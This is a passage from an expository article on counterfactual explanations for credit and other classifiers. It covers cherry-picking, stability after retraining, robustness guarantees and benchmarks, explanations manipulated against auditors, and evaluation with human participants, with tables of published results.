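The choice also lets a lender hide things. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's own ranking. In one example, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the lender ranks five valid counterfactuals by the number of features changed, the best one raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. If the lender ranks them by distance on rescaled features, the best one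 raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The distances are almost equal, at 1.044 for the explanation that mentions gender and 1.025 for the one that doesn't. A lender that picks its ranking after seeing the results can therefore avoid mentioning gender and still appear to follow a reasonable rule.

### When the developer retrains the model

An applicant may need months to act on an explanation, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested how often old counterfactuals fail after retraining. For each of six tabular datasets, they trained a network and found counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 networks with different random seeds, and another 100 with the same starting weights but one training record left out.

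The table shows how often the nearest counterfactuals, by Euclidean distance, failed in the new networks. It also shows the results for Stable Neighbor Search, the paper's method, which starts from such a counterfactual and searches nearby for a more stable one.

| Dataset | Nearest: fails with one record left out | Nearest: fails with new seed | Stable: fails with new seed | Distance, nearest | Distance, stable |
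|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| CTG (fetal heart rates) | 48% | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 35% | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| HELOC (credit) | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 27% | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |

Another common method failed 94% of the time on Seizure. These failure rates are high given that leaving out a single record is about the smallest change a developer could make to the training data.

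Moving farther from the original input doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a linear model with two classes, a point farther from the original is also farther past the single boundary, but in a deep network, moving away from one boundary can bring the point close to another. Distance explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. Stable Neighbor Search instead looks for points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. These points are still farther from the original than the nearest counterfactuals, about 15 times as far on HELOC.

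These experiments changed inputs freely, but retraining can also undo the effect of removing them. If retraining adds one point to every application in the lender's model, a set must be worth at least five points to change the prediction. {age}, {address, job} and {balance, credit application} no longer change it, but the other two sets, {address, balance} and {job, balance}, are worth five points each and still do. A search that stops at the first change of class often returns a set that barely changes the class, so it helps to report the margin.

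A counterfactual that fails after retraining was still correct for the original model. The failure matters if someone uses the counterfactual as advice, or as evidence about what any model would learn from the data.

### Guarantees that an explanation will survive

*Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that covers every model whose weights each differ from the original's by at most δ. The test calculates the lowest score that any of these models could give the counterfactual. If even that score puts the counterfactual in the desired class, the counterfactual is *Δ-robust*.

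Suppose the prediction changes when the score −x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. For the input (0.7, 0.5), raising x₂ to 0.7 is just enough. But if each weight can move by 0.1, the worst-case score is −1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, which is −0.14 at the new point, so the counterfactual isn't robust. Making it robust requires raising x₂ to 0.86, a change of 0.36 instead of 0.20.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alternates between two solver calls. The first finds the nearest point that gets the desired prediction from every model on a list. The second finds the allowed model that scores this point lowest and adds it to the list. The process stops when every allowed model gives the point the desired prediction. To keep the result realistic, the search stays in the region spanned by the original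 input and several robust training examples.

Researchers generated robust counterfactuals for 50 inputs from each of four datasets and tested them on 20 retrained networks. All of them remained valid, compared with 49% to 89% of those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. On HELOC, the robust counterfactuals were about 27% farther from the original inputs. On the other three datasets they were closer, but the researchers had tuned all the methods for validity after retraining, not for distance.

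The guarantee assumes that the new network has the same architecture and that no weight moves by more than δ. Retraining from a new random seed can easily break the second assumption. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. They instead limit how the outputs change, assuming that the changed models' average output at any given input equals the original model's, that outputs vary little between the changed models on realistic data, and that no model's output changes too steeply as the input changes.

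Their measure of stability samples k points xᵢ at random around the counterfactual x and computes

R = the average of m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖,

where m is the original model's confidence in the desired class and γ limits how steeply any changed model's output can vary. If the changed model also differs little from the original on average around x, its confidence at x is at least R − ε with a probability of at least

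1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²)).

Here γₘ is the limit for the original model, σ is the spread of the sampled points, and ε is a margin that must not be too small. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual will probably remain valid.

γ is usually unknown, so their algorithms replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with the observed difference |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|. The proof doesn't cover this version, but in tests on 50 networks retrained with new seeds, it still raised validity on HELOC from 13.5% to 98.5%, while the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.11 to 0.29. On German Credit, validity rose from 27% to 99% and the distance from 0.48 to 1.20.

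The 13.5% makes me doubt that the assumption about averages holds for points near a boundary. The original network gave these points a confidence of at least 0.5, so under that assumption the new networks should average at least 0.5 on them too, yet most of their outputs were lower. This is probably because a search for the nearest counterfactual picks out points where one particular network's confidence is unusually high. Hamman and colleagues also prove that, for any counterfactual, someone can deliberately build a similar model under which it fails.

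### Which methods survive which changes

Until recently, researchers tested each method on retrained models of their own choosing. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods on the same model changes. They trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The kinds of change included new seeds, resampled data, flipped labels, different architectures and small random shifts in the weights.

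The table shows the share of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature usually varies.

| Method | Breast Cancer: still valid | Breast Cancer: distance | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 68% | 1.16 | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS (survives random weight shifts) | 59% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.36 |
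| Nearest training example | 95% | 1.55 | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE (survives in 32 retrained networks) | 97% | 1.86 | 98% | 0.92 |
| RNCE (nearest Δ-robust training example) | 99% | 1.57 | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX, stricter setting (high, steady confidence nearby) | 100% | 2.62 | 100% | 1.37 |

Whether a counterfactual stays valid depends heavily on how the network changes. On Breast Cancer, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid after small weight shifts, but only 11% did after retraining with a new seed. Weight shifts changed 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new seeds and 4.9% for resampled data. A guarantee about small weight shifts therefore covers the mildest change in the study.

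Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) designed RNCE, presented in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, because their earlier algorithm could fail to find a robust counterfactual. RNCE's guarantee doesn't cover models trained with new seeds or architectures either, but nearly all of its counterfactuals stayed valid on such models. On HELOC, requiring the nearest training example to be Δ-robust raised validity from 83% to 99% and distance only from 0.86 to 0.95, so the robustness test is a useful filter even where its proof doesn't apply.

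A method whose counterfactuals usually remain valid after retraining can still fail in other ways. On the Wine Quality dataset, 93% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME still worked after retraining, but 27% of all the counterfactuals it returned had not worked on the original network. Only 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after retraining.

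The benchmark covers only tabular data with two classes, and only one form of stability. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa et al., 2026) lists three others: similar inputs should get similar explanations, a counterfactual should remain valid when someone carries it out imperfectly, and it should hold across several models in use at the same time. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that handle small deviations by returning a region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point.

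### Models trained to mislead an auditor

A lender can also design the model itself to produce misleading explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data that seemed to treat two groups equally, because the counterfactuals for both groups required changes of similar size. But when they slightly altered one group's inputs by a fixed amount, the same search found changes 2 to 20 times smaller. In one illustration, adding half a year to a man's age let the search find a much easier way for him to get a loan. The models were as accurate as ordinary ones.

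The trick exploits step-by-step searches, which can give very different results after a slight change in starting point. An auditor can repeat the search from several random starting points and slightly altered inputs, and compare the results between groups. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, searching fewer features and using a simpler model all made manipulation harder. Trying every small set of removals avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a starting point.

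Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated through the training data. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) shows that tampering with this data can make the recommended changes harder to carry out for one person, a group or everyone. An auditor who examines only the finished model may not discover the cause.

Cherry-picking is even harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues found that explanations often vary more with ordinary choices of method and settings than with deliberate selection, so even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell whether an explanation was cherry-picked. Reproducing the reported explanation doesn't settle this, because the lender may have withheld a better one. Hinns and colleagues recommend using standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards.

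An auditor who can run the model can test a sensitive input such as gender more directly by changing only that input in every refused application and counting how many decisions change. A count of zero doesn't rule out an effect of gender, because gender may matter only in combination with another input, or the model may infer it from other inputs.

### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to its reader, but researchers seldom check for this. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which only about 21% of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations included an evaluation by people.

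Many evaluations measure which explanation people prefer or how satisfied they are with it. The chemists, for example, preferred to see a whole nitro group removed, but nobody tested whether this explanation helped them predict the GNN's next decision. People may also be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them, as the woman in the gender example might have been.

A controlled study should compare people who see counterfactuals with people who see a different explanation or none. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) makes this comparison with participants who estimate house prices with a model's help. The researchers expected counterfactuals that give ranges of values to produce the largest increases in understanding and in reliance on the model. But greater reliance is good only when the model is right, so a study should also include cases where it is wrong.

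Researchers can test whether explanations help people predict decisions by asking participants what the model will do with new inputs. They can also plant errors in some of the records and count how often participants notice that an error affected the outcome, which tests whether explanations help people contest decisions. Without such results, it is safer to describe a counterfactual set as a fact about the model than to claim that it improves understanding.

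### What to report with an explanation

The table lists what to report with an explanation, using {balance, credit application} from the lender's model as an example. The stability figures are invented.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Removal operation | We replaced both inputs with values typical of past applicants. |
| Class change | The decision changed from refused to approved. The score fell from 12 to 8, and the limit is 9. |
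| Irreducibility | We tested every smaller subset. Removing only one of the two inputs leaves the loan refused. |
| Alternatives | We tested all 31 possible sets and found four other irreducible ones, including age alone. We chose this one because it takes the least time, a rule we set in advance. |
| Stability | The change still led to approval in 31 of 50 models retrained with new random seeds. We didn't test other kinds of retraining. |
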